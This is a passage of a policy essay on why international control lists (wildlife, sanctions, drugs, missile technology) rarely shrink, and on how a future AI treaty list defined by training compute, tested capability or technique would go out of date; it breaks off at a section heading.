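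The lack of criteria had not led to many downgrades before. Mackown, who chaired a working group on the problem, told its first meeting that other treaties review their lists regularly but that the Bern Convention had no "review culture", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025). The group could not agree whether to propose criteria, which might have to differ for raising and lowering protection. In December 2025 the standing committee decided to start revising the criteria and the procedure, according to the Council of Europe's *45th meeting of the Standing Committee*. The plan was to adopt a new system in 2026.

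The same meeting report describes a related list, which names the species and habitats for which governments designate protected sites. Governments were reluctant to add to it because each new entry meant more sites to designate. This suggests that governments add items less readily when doing so creates work for them.

The treaty change did not by itself loosen protection within the EU, because the EU's Habitats Directive also protected the wolf. The EU amended that law in June 2025. Campaigners brought a second case against the amendment in August, according to The European Nature Trust, which supports them. The Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of Justice of the European Union* (2026) lists a third, brought by a Dutch group. No ruling is known in any of the three. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had opened an inquiry into how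 the Commission collected its data, but closed it because a similar complaint was already before the court, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman closes enquiry into data collection*.

The wolf had several advantages over other listed items. Its numbers had visibly grown, and farmers knew when wolves had killed their sheep and could complain to their governments. A sponsor with 27 votes also took up the farmers' cause. Switzerland had made much the same request for years without the support of such a bloc.

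### Removing names from the Al-Qaida and ISIL list

The UN Security Council's list for Al-Qaida and ISIL names people and organisations. Governments must freeze the assets of those listed, block arms supplies to them and stop listed people from travelling. A committee of the Council's 15 members manages the list and normally decides by consensus.

Someone on the list can ask an independent Ombudsperson, whose office the Council created in 2009, to review the case. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner or their lawyer, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation.

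At first, any one member of the committee could keep a name on the list, whatever the Ombudsperson had found. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, told Canadian parliamentarians that a single refusal would mean "all of the work was for nothing", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. In 2011 the Council reversed the rule, and a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing now comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members want to keep it or the matter goes to the full Council. Prost said neither had ever happened.

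This reversal makes removal much easier. Suppose each of the 15 members independently has a 10 percent chance of opposing a removal. Under ordinary consensus, the removal has about a 21 percent chance of passing (0.9^15). Under the reversed rule, it fails only if all 15 oppose it, which is practically impossible. Even if each member had a 90 percent chance of opposing it, the removal would succeed about 79 percent of the time, unless someone took it to the Council. Real members do not decide independently, but the permanent members include rivals such as the United States, Russia and China, which makes unanimous opposition less likely.

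The reversed rule also applies when the government that originally asked for a listing proposes removing it. If a different government requests the removal without going through the Ombudsperson, the committee decides by ordinary consensus.

### What happened after the rule changed

By 26 September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through the full process (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). Successful petitions removed 66 people and 28 organisations from the list. The table compares the total with the figure for February 2019 (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2019).

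| | Up to February 2019 | February 2019 to September 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 57 | 14 | 71 |
| Denied | 17 | 14 | 31 |
| Share granted | 77% | 50% | 70% |

The drop from 77 to 50 percent could mean that people with the strongest cases applied first, or that later Ombudspersons were more cautious. The reversed rule effectively moved the decision from the most reluctant government to the Ombudsperson, who has often concluded that a name should stay, so the list did not empty.

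No clean count of removals from before 2011 exists to compare with these figures. A better comparison is the UN's Iraq sanctions list, which still depends on consensus. Žbogar, a Slovenian diplomat who chaired the list's committee, told the Security Council that delisting had stalled. The committee had approved one removal during Slovenia's term, 65 people and 10 organisations were still listed, and four cases were pending. The comparison is imperfect because the lists cover different people and threats, but it fits the view that the decision rule matters. In July 2024 the Council created new procedures and a contact point for people on its other sanctions lists, but left the Ombudsperson responsible only for the Al-Qaida and ISIL list, according to the UN's *Procedures for delisting*.

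The Council can also remove people from the list itself for openly political reasons, as it did in 2025 with Syria's transitional president and interior minister. The Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* notes that delegates linked the decision to Syria's economic recovery. Powerful governments wanted those two removals, so the Ombudsperson matters more for people whom no government is eager to help.

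### Why people can challenge a listing and chemicals cannot

A person on the list has a claim to due process, including being told the accusations and having someone independent consider a defence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice upheld such a claim when it annulled an EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN list, largely because he had no fair chance to contest the evidence. If more courts had done the same, governments might have been unable to apply the sanctions at all, so states that wanted an effective list had a reason to accept a procedure for removing people from it.

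A chemical has no such claim. A company may object to a listing because it loses sales, but no treaty treats the listing as an accusation that the company has a right to answer. A listed person also has a very strong personal reason to start the process, which avoids the problem that nobody wants to prepare a removal. The reversed voting rule could still work for lists that don't name people. A chemical treaty could let an expert committee's recommendation to remove an entry take effect unless all the parties opposed it, but governments would have to want this without pressure from a court.

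The Ombudsperson received no petitions in the six months to September 2024, even though listed people have strong personal incentives to file them. The Ombudsperson suspected that many did not know the office existed. Seven states also never answered the Ombudsperson's requests for information in the two cases that the committee completed in that period.

The Council must also renew the office's mandate, which ends in June 2027 according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, while the names on the list have no expiry date. Renewal needs nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could end the arrangement that keeps one government from blocking a removal. The Council was already struggling with routine business in 2026. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by August its members had still not agreed on who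 should lead its committees that year.

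## What does a list that does not shrink cost, and what does it protect?

The best-documented drawback of a list that does not shrink is that governments find ways around it. Bolivia left the 1961 drug convention over the coca leaf and rejoined on its own terms thirteen months later. The United States reinterpreted an agreement on missile exports after it failed to get the list changed. Lasting entries have probably also slowed medical research and wasted inspectors' time, but the evidence for this is weaker. A lasting list can also prevent harm that governments could not undo, and it protects companies that invest in safer substitutes. The value of this protection depends largely on whether anyone is collecting evidence about the old entries.

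### Research on LSD and psilocybin

The 1971 drug convention put LSD and psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", in Schedule I. Governments may allow Schedule I drugs only for science and very limited medical purposes, and researchers need special authorisation. Nutt (2015) argued in *Illegal Drugs Laws* that the United Nations drug conventions had inadvertently restricted medical and life sciences research perhaps more than anything else.

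In *Effects of Schedule I drug laws on neuroscience research and treatment innovation*, Nutt, King and Nichols argue that the drugs went into Schedule I because governments assumed they had no medical benefit, and that nobody considered their physical harms. If so, the listing partly sustains itself. A drug stays in Schedule I because it has no proven medical use, and the rules of Schedule I make it harder to prove one.

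Their claim that no process exists for reviewing these decisions is too strong as applied to the treaty, since the Commission on Narcotic Drugs moved dronabinol to a less strict schedule in 1991. But WHO's drug committee has no timetable for reviewing old entries, and *How Drug Control Policy and Practice Undermine Access to Controlled Medicines* (2017) cites critics who think the committee evaluates some substances too rarely.

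Research on these drugs did collapse. Doctors treated tens of thousands of patients with psychedelics in the 1950s and 1960s, according to *The Use of Psychedelics in the Treatment of Medical Conditions*, and very few in the decades that followed. In the United States, however, the main restrictions came before the treaty:

| Year | Event | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | A new drug law leads to stricter rules for clinical trials | National |
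| 1966 | The United States bans LSD | National |
| 1970 | The Controlled Substances Act puts psychedelics in the strictest American schedule | National |
| 1971 | Governments agree on the convention | Treaty |
| 1976 | The convention takes effect | Treaty |
| 1980 | The United States joins it | Treaty |

*The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* dates the restrictions on American research from 1962, and *Psychedelics for Cancer Pain and Associated Psychological Distress* attributes severe limits on that research to the 1970 act. The decline in research began before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though it may have made the decline harder to reverse. The treaty could be more to blame in countries that wrote their drug laws to comply with it.

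Disappointing results are another possible cause. Doctors ran no controlled studies of psychedelic therapy in its first decade, from 1954 to 1964. *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects* re-evaluated the controlled studies run between 1965 and 1977 and concluded that the therapy had no durable effects. *A Systematic Review of Reporting Practices in Psychedelic Clinical Trials* describes two early American trials of LSD for alcoholism. In one, LSD did slightly better than the comparison treatment after two months, but the effect soon faded. In the other, the stimulant methylphenidate seemed better than LSD at producing the supposedly therapeutic experience.

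These trials may not have been a fair test. Earlier doctors had considered psychotherapy essential, but the researchers gave patients little or none, partly because the 1962 rules favoured trials of a drug on its own. Regulation may therefore have contributed to the poor results as well as to the small number of studies.

National governments also have more freedom than the treaty's critics sometimes suggest. Nutt recommended that the United Kingdom move cannabis to a less strict national schedule without waiting for the conventions to change. Heroin is in the two most restrictive schedules of the 1961 convention, yet British doctors can prescribe it for severe pain. American regulators published their first draft guidance on psychedelic trials in June 2023. In July, Australia began letting psychiatrists prescribe psilocybin for some depressed patients, although the drug was still in Schedule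 I of the 1971 convention.

There is fair evidence that strict scheduling slowed research, but only weak evidence that the treaty did so independently of national law. A better test would compare how long researchers wait for approval in countries with the same treaty obligations but different national rules.

### Bolivia leaves over the coca leaf

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves and drunk coca tea for thousands of years. The leaf contains about 0.1 to 1 percent cocaine. The 1961 convention lists it in Schedule I alongside cocaine, and a separate article required governments to end coca chewing within 25 years of the treaty taking effect.

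Bolivia first tried to amend that article. WOLA, a human rights organisation that supported Bolivia's position, reports that 18 countries opposed the amendment, which was enough to stop it. By then, Bolivia's constitution protected coca as part of the country's cultural heritage, so the government could not comply with both the constitution and the treaty.

Bolivia therefore gave notice in June 2011 that it would leave the treaty, and its withdrawal took effect on 1 January 2012. It applied to rejoin almost immediately, with a reservation, which is a formal statement that part of a treaty will not apply to the state making it. In the reservation, published in the United Nations' *Bolivia (Plurinational State of): Communication*, Bolivia claimed the right to allow coca chewing, coca tea and other uses of the natural leaf on its territory, along with the cultivation and trade needed to supply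 them. It promised to continue controlling illegal cultivation.

Under the treaty, such a reservation stands unless a third of the parties object within a year. UNODC, the United Nations drug office, puts that threshold at 61 of the 183 parties in *Bolivia to re-accede to UN drug convention* (2013). Only 15 objected, including the United States, Russia, Mexico and the United Kingdom, according to the United Nations' *Bolivia (Plurinational State of): Accession* (2013). Bolivia became a party again on 10 February 2013.

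Fewer than a tenth of the parties had been enough to block the amendment, which would have changed the rule for everyone. Opposition of about the same size could not block the reservation, which exempted only Bolivia, because that required a third of the parties. Leaving and rejoining was therefore an easier way to get a change than amending the treaty, even though it was more disruptive.

The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance with the drug treaties, had urged governments to object. UNGASS on Drugs' *Bolivia wins a rightful victory on the coca leaf* quotes the Board's warning that the move "would undermine the integrity of the global drug control system". Most of the governments that objected seem to have disliked the procedure more than coca chewing itself. Mexico argued that the convention could achieve its aims only if it remained intact.

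Their concern was reasonable, because a treaty means little if members can leave whenever a rule becomes inconvenient and rejoin without it. But the immediate damage was small. No other government seems to have repeated the manoeuvre under this treaty, and Bolivia passed a law committing it to follow the convention while it was outside, except for the provisions it was trying to escape. Japan, by contrast, left the whaling convention altogether.

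### The coca review of 2023 to 2026

The reservation covered only Bolivia, so in June 2023 the Bolivian government asked WHO to review the listing itself. Colombia formally supported the request a year later. WHO's *Coca leaf* (2025), the draft scientific review, found that the leaf had low toxicity in animal studies, that nobody had reported a fatal overdose from traditional use, and that the limited research available did not show significant dependence. It also found that extracting cocaine from the leaf is simple and profitable.

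In October 2025, WHO's drug committee recommended keeping coca leaf in Schedule I. A WHO official told the commission in December that a substance can qualify for the 1961 schedules if it has similar potential for abuse and similar ill effects to a drug already listed, or if people can convert it into one (CND Blog, *Reconvened 68th Session CND*, 2025). The committee accepted that traditional use did not appear to pose a serious risk to public health, but decided that the leaf met the conversion test.

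Bolivia and Colombia had spent nearly three years on their request, but the commission did not vote on it when it met in March 2026 because WHO had not proposed a change. At the same session, the commission added three new synthetic drugs to the schedules (WHO, 2026).

By then, the original reason for the listing largely no longer applied. In the 1950s, WHO's experts considered coca chewing a form of addiction, but a brief WHO discussion in 1992 had already relied instead on how easily cocaine can be extracted. An entry can legitimately stay on a list for a new reason, but that reason needs to be convincing by itself.

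Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca Chronicles*, argue that coca leaf is not "convertible" into cocaine, because the term refers to changing one molecule into another and producers only separate out cocaine that is already in the leaf. They say that the committee had never used the convertibility argument in its earlier reviews of psychoactive plants. They also point out that the convention's controls on growing coca would remain if the leaf left the schedules, because they are in other articles. Jelsma (2026), in *The World Health Organization coca review*, adds that the committee never explained why delisting would weaken controls on cocaine.

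The remaining controls matter more than the argument over the word. If governments would still have to license growers and control international trade without the listing, the committee needed to identify what protection the listing adds. WHO answers that coca cultivation and the cocaine market are expanding and that the listing reduces the risk. This is plausible, but the market has expanded while the leaf was listed. The United Nations estimates that global cocaine production reached a record 3,708 tons in 2023.

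Jelsma and Walsh calculate that making a kilogram of cocaine from coca tea would take about 700,000 tea bags and cost almost $90,000 at Colombian shop prices, while a kilogram sells wholesale in Europe for around $20,000. Traffickers would therefore not buy tea bags. The calculation is less informative about bulk legal shipments of leaf, which would be much cheaper, or about growers who might sell part of a legal crop to traffickers.

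Keeping the listing mainly harms people outside the national exemptions. WHO says that traditional uses permitted under national law are unaffected. But Jelsma and Walsh report that Andean migrants in Europe still face prosecution for bringing coca products home for their own use, and that traders who supply consumers in Chile and Argentina have to smuggle the leaf. Farmers also cannot develop an ordinary export market for it. Nobody seems to have measured these harms against the risk of diversion.

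### Drones under a missile agreement

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, is a voluntary arrangement in which 35 governments restrict exports of missiles and related technology. Its stricter class, Category I, covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items and judge Category II exports case by case.

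*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains where the limits came from. The weight limit was a cautious estimate of the lightest nuclear weapon a country of concern was likely to build. American officials based the range limit on the size of the Korean peninsula, the most compact region where they expected such missiles to spread. These limits made sense for missiles in the 1980s, but they also came to cover large, slow surveillance drones.

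The United States raised the problem with its partners in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed treating drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, while leaving cruise missiles under the old rule. Ford (2020), the official responsible, writes in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the proposal went through five meetings of technical experts, two meetings of another MTCR forum and two full plenaries. The partners decide by consensus, and some would not agree. In remarks from the same month as that account, published by New Paradigms Forum as *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, Ford said the United States would not let its interests be "forever held hostage by consensus decision-making".

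On 24 July 2020 the American government applied its proposal alone, deciding that the presumption would no longer be an obstacle to exports of slow drones. Ford argued that this was consistent with the guidelines because a presumption is not a prohibition and each government makes the final decision on its own exports.

This is a fair reading of the word "presumption", but it fits less clearly with the guidelines as a whole, which provide for Category I exports only on "rare occasions". A government that overcomes the presumption for one sale is making an exception, but doing so in advance for a whole class of aircraft comes close to changing the list.

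The policy continued to loosen. The Biden administration kept the 2020 change, and in January 2025 it gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 large drones to Saudi Arabia.

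The agreed limits have not changed. *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, the law firm Steptoe's guide to an American rule of August 2026, notes that missile-related controls still apply to any drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

The main drawback of loosening control in this way is that governments lose a common standard. The 2018 proposal would have given all 35 partners the same speed limit, a shared method of measuring speed and a definition of "cruise missile". After a reinterpretation, every government can set its own standard and change it again later. Ford himself wrote that an agreed change would have been far better for the regime. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) quotes critics who feared that other exporters would sidestep the guidelines too.

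Some also feared that drones would be only the first step. According to Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), former American official Vann Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could help legitimise relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles. In 2025, CSIS called for more exports of American missiles as well as drones. This is the argument Van Diepen expected, although it comes from a think tank and is not government policy.

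It is less certain how much harm the unchanged limits did before 2020. CSIS argues that American refusals led Turkey, South Korea and Israel to develop their own drones and left the market open to China. Its example is Ukraine, which had Turkish Bayraktar drones in 2022 rather than American ones. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the Category I limit, so the strong presumption would not have applied to an American drone of that size. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research organisation, said in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones outside Category I. The old limits probably cost American companies some sales of large drones, but they cannot explain the success of every foreign competitor.

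### Time spent on obsolete entries

An obsolete entry can take up licensing, inspection and laboratory work that would do more good elsewhere. The amount of work depends on how many people still trade or use the item. The Caribbean monk seal stayed on the CITES list for a long time but created almost no work for customs officers, since there were no seals to inspect. An outdated limit on a popular product is a much greater burden. For example, one American export control covered most commercially available drones until August 2026, when a new rule raised its flight-time limit from 30 minutes to three hours. The change freed many of those drones from licensing for most destinations.

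As a rough illustration, suppose a customs laboratory can test 1,000 shipments a year and 27 percent of its tests are for species that no longer need their controls. If those species left the list, the laboratory could test 1,000 shipments of the remaining species instead of 730, an increase of 37 percent. The 27 percent is the failure rate from the completed CITES reviews, but those species may account for far less than 27 percent of trade, so the real gain could be close to zero.

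The evidence for this burden is therefore weak for lists of species and chemicals, and somewhat better for numerical limits on technology. Customs and licensing agencies could improve the evidence with little effort by recording how many hours they spend on each entry.

### Substitutes and repeated lobbying

One benefit of permanence is that it rewards companies that replace a controlled product. IPEN relied partly on this argument when it objected to reopening the UV-328 entry. Suppose a company can spend $15 million on a safer substitute that will earn it $3 million a year for ten years, as long as the old chemical stays banned. If the ban is permanent, the company earns $30 million, twice what it spent. If there is a 20 percent chance at the end of each year that governments will lift the ban, its expected earnings fall to about $13.4 million, and it would be better off not investing.

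By promising five years' notice before any delisting took effect, governments could solve this problem without making the ban permanent. The company would then be sure of earning back its $15 million. The case for permanence is also weaker if delisting requires new evidence that the old chemical is harmless. The company may still lose money, but it no longer has to fear a competitor getting the ban lifted through political influence.

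The argument applies mainly to manufactured products. Investors are not looking to develop a substitute for a species such as the peregrine falcon, and some of the companies that gained from strict limits on large drones were foreign suppliers with fewer scruples about their customers. There is little direct evidence of how much treaty bans increase investment in substitutes, though the effect is plausible wherever a substitute costs more than the original.

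A lasting list may also discourage lobbying. If an industry has a 10 percent chance of getting its product delisted at each conference, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten conferences. Its opponents have to win every time, and a campaign group may run out of money before a manufacturer does. If everyone believed that delisting was impossible, neither side would need to spend money on lobbying.

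But an industry that cannot change the list may lobby for something else. Kimball reports that large American weapons manufacturers lobbied for years before the government reinterpreted the drone rules in 2020. Chemical users can ask for exemptions, and exporters for easier licences. It might be more effective to limit how often governments can propose the same removal, for example by requiring new evidence or a wait of two conferences after a proposal is defeated. This would reduce repeated lobbying without making every mistake permanent.

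### When is it worth waiting?

The case for keeping an item listed permanently is strongest when removing it by mistake would cause irreversible harm. A species that traders wipe out does not return, and nobody can collect a persistent pollutant from the sea. The MTCR guidelines rule out exports of factories for Category I systems, because a country that receives such a factory can become a supplier itself. Coca leaf is a less clear case, because governments could ban a legal export trade again if it fed the cocaine market, although by then many farmers would depend on it.

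Governments have a reason to wait if delisting an item could cause irreversible harm, even when delisting looks worthwhile on present evidence. They can delist the item later, but they may be unable to repair the damage if they delist it too soon. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives "option value".

Suppose a listed chemical has a 20 percent chance of still being dangerous. If it is dangerous, delisting it does irreversible harm worth 100. If it is harmless, keeping it listed costs 2 a year, or 40 over 20 years. A study that would settle the question takes five years. The expected cost of a mistake is then:

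- **Delist now:** 0.2 × 100 = 20.
- **Keep it listed for 20 years:** 0.8 × 40 = 32.
- **Wait for the study, and delist if the chemical is harmless:** 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Delisting now is better than keeping the chemical listed for 20 years, and it also meets the earlier formula for a justified removal. But waiting for the study is better than either. Waiting has an option value of 12, the difference between 20 and 8, so the study is worth up to 12.

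Waiting stops being the best choice if any one of several numbers changes:

| Assumption | Delist now | Keep for 20 years | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | **20** | **32** | **8** |
| Only a 5% chance of danger | 5 | 38 | 9.5 |
| The study takes 15 years | 20 | 32 | 24 |
| Quick relisting limits the harm to 20 | 4 | 32 | 8 |

If any of these three changes occurs, the parties should delist the chemical immediately. Quick relisting is the easiest of the three for a treaty to bring about.

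The calculation also assumes that someone carries out the study. If nobody does, the chemical stays on the list for 20 years, a loss of 32. With the original numbers, waiting is better than delisting now only if the study has more than a 50 percent chance of taking place. For real lists, the chance is often lower. WHO's coca review was its first full look at the leaf in more than 30 years, and some CITES reviews never began because no government volunteered. Option value is therefore a good defence of a list only if its keepers review old entries.

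### Reluctance to list something for good

The same reasoning can make governments slower to list an item in the first place. Suppose an unlisted chemical has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it does 4 units of harm each year it goes uncontrolled. If it is harmless, controlling it does 2 units of harm a year. As before, a study takes five years and the period is 20 years.

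| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| List now, and delist after the study if harmless | 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 5 |
| Wait for the study, and list if dangerous | 0.5 × 4 × 5 = 10 |
| List now with no possibility of delisting | 0.5 × 2 × 20 = 20 |

Governments should list the chemical at once if they can delist it later. If they cannot, they do better to wait, which may expose people to a dangerous chemical for five years. A rule that protects every existing entry can therefore leave new dangers uncontrolled for longer.

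Some indirect evidence suggests that governments think this way. At the 2025 Stockholm conference, they requested exemptions "just in case". They also listed chlorpyrifos there, with exemptions and an opt-out available, but not under the Rotterdam Convention, which offers neither. However, the voting rules also differ, and the Rotterdam objectors mostly talked about costs, not permanence.

The drug conventions probably don't offer better evidence that the difficulty of removing items discourages additions. The United Nations drug office has counted more than 1,400 new psychoactive substances, and the commission placed only 89 of them under control in just over a decade. But the office describes the 89 as the most harmful and persistent, so the small share probably reflects that selection and the work of assessing each substance more than fear of being unable to reverse a listing.

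A treaty's members could test whether permanence makes governments reluctant to list chemicals by offering a fixed review date with some new listings. If governments that had opposed listing a chemical agreed to it on those terms, permanence was probably part of their objection. If they still refused, they were more likely protecting an industry or its customers.

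## How would a treaty list for AI age?

No treaty list for AI is in force as of early December 2026. If governments agreed on one, it would probably go out of date much faster than the lists of chemicals and species. Each year, a fixed limit on training compute misses a larger number of dangerous models and catches a larger number of harmless ones. The parties would therefore have to tighten some controls and loosen others every year or so. The existing drafts differ mainly in what happens when the parties can't agree.

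Recent diplomacy has not come close to producing a control list for AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to found an intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai, but no control list is known to come with it (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September and agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). In November, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended with two more years of discussion and no binding rules. Those talks work by consensus (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

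### Entries defined by training compute

A compute entry might cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limits of this kind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task. They would rather limit models by capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, whereas a developer can estimate its compute.

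Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate this gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and a limit fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year.

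| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold gain | Operations needed, sixfold gain | Chips needed for 90 days, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 13,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 60 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 10 |

The chips in the last column are Nvidia H100s, which many AI companies use. The numbers are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. Their draft would have governments monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the sixfold trend continued for four years, a model that takes 13,000 chips today would take 16 or fewer, so the cluster would not be monitored.

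The trend may not last that long, but monitoring can fall behind even if it ends sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same calculation with the threefold estimate. Training that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later, so inspectors have to watch more and more small clusters to detect the same capability. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

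A limit of 10^26 training operations would already be too high. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all earlier models when they came out. He adds that outsiders had usually overestimated the company's training compute.

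In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The news is less bad for the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training above 10^24 operations, a limit a hundred times lower that would probably still cover the leading models. But the gap in compute between the leading companies and smaller, unmonitored developers is narrower than people thought.

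### Why moving the limit does not fix it

A fixed compute limit also catches more harmless models over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $50 million today would cost about $13 million in five years, and many more companies could afford one. Some would train models for narrow purposes such as driving cars. Others would use compute inefficiently and cross the limit with a model that a more skilled rival could match with a tenth of the compute.

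Governments could correct the old export limits on computer speed by raising them, because the limits' main fault was that they covered too many computers. Raising an AI limit would release some harmless models but also miss more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the opposite. Reducing both errors requires adding a rule that isn't a numerical limit, such as an exemption for particular uses. Scher and colleagues' draft allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

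The parties could instead write a formula into the treaty that lowers the limit automatically as algorithms improve. This would avoid a vote each year, but the limit could not keep falling for long. A limit that started at 10^24 and fell sixfold a year would reach 10^22 in about two and a half years, and the treaty would then ban a week's work on 16 chips. The formula also needs a good estimate of algorithmic progress. If it assumed a threefold yearly gain when the true gain was sixfold, the limit would be eight times too high after three years.

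This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on AI algorithms. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that with limits on compute alone, governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. That might be impossible, and they consider it wrong even if possible. If they are right, a compute list without research limits can work only temporarily. Governments that find research limits unacceptable should expect to replace the compute entries within a few years.

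AI companies have begun to discuss another measure, "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and agree not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

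Loss measures a result of training, so a more efficient algorithm would not let a model stay under a limit on loss, as it can with a limit on compute. But Kaplan, who welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures in response, warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

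### Entries defined by tested capability

A capability entry would cover any model that passes a certain test, however its developer trained it. These entries can age quickly because the tests soon become too easy for new models. One example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026 a model scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

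If a treaty had controlled every model that scored above 50 percent on this test, the entry would have covered nothing in July 2025. Fourteen months later it would have covered the best model, but the test could no longer have distinguished that model from a much stronger one. Once cheap models passed 50 percent too, it would have covered much of the industry. Skill at mathematics is also not dangerous in itself, but a test of hacking or biology would go out of date in the same way if models improved as fast on it.

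Ho and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests, so that they could place all the models and tests on one scale. The expected score of a model on a test is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

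The equation shows why tests saturate suddenly. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. If a test has an α of 10, a model's score goes from 5 to 95 percent with a gain of about 0.59 units, which would take 13 months at that rate. A treaty could set its limit on the common scale. As old tests saturated, the parties could then add harder ones without renegotiating the limit.

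However, a single scale can hide the abilities that matter most. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that models have different strengths. Some of Anthropic's models, for example, did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. A model built for hacking might be dangerous despite an unremarkable overall score. The hardest tests are also the most difficult to place on the scale, because so few models have scored well on them. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that these tests were well beyond the best models, but suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty. The results on Tier 4 suggest that they had.

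A capability entry can also become too strict. If software companies repair the flaws that a certain level of AI can find, a model at that level becomes less dangerous, even though its test results still put it on the list. And a model can only be tested once it exists, which is too late for a treaty meant to prevent certain models from ever existing.

### Entries defined by technique

Entries could also name particular methods of building AI, as a chemical schedule names compounds, but the list would then miss any methods researchers invented later. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement prohibiting only machine learning might encourage developers to look for methods outside the definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem with nerve agents that resembled the listed ones but fell just outside the entries. Chemists may need years to develop such an agent, while an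 AI researcher can sometimes try a new algorithm in days.

Old techniques would meanwhile stay on the list after they had become ordinary or fallen out of use. An entry for an unused method does little harm, like the listing of an extinct seal, but if every phone used a listed method, the entry would need constant enforcement or, more likely, everyone would ignore it.

Scher and colleagues' draft would list what is allowed instead of what is prohibited. For training above 10^22 operations, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. New techniques would be prohibited until approved, so a delay in updating the list could not let a dangerous one through. But a delay could also block a safer way of building AI, and its inventor would have to persuade the treaty's technical body to approve it. This seems a good default if new techniques are usually dangerous and a bad one if most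 are harmless improvements.

### How quickly the list would fill with obsolete entries

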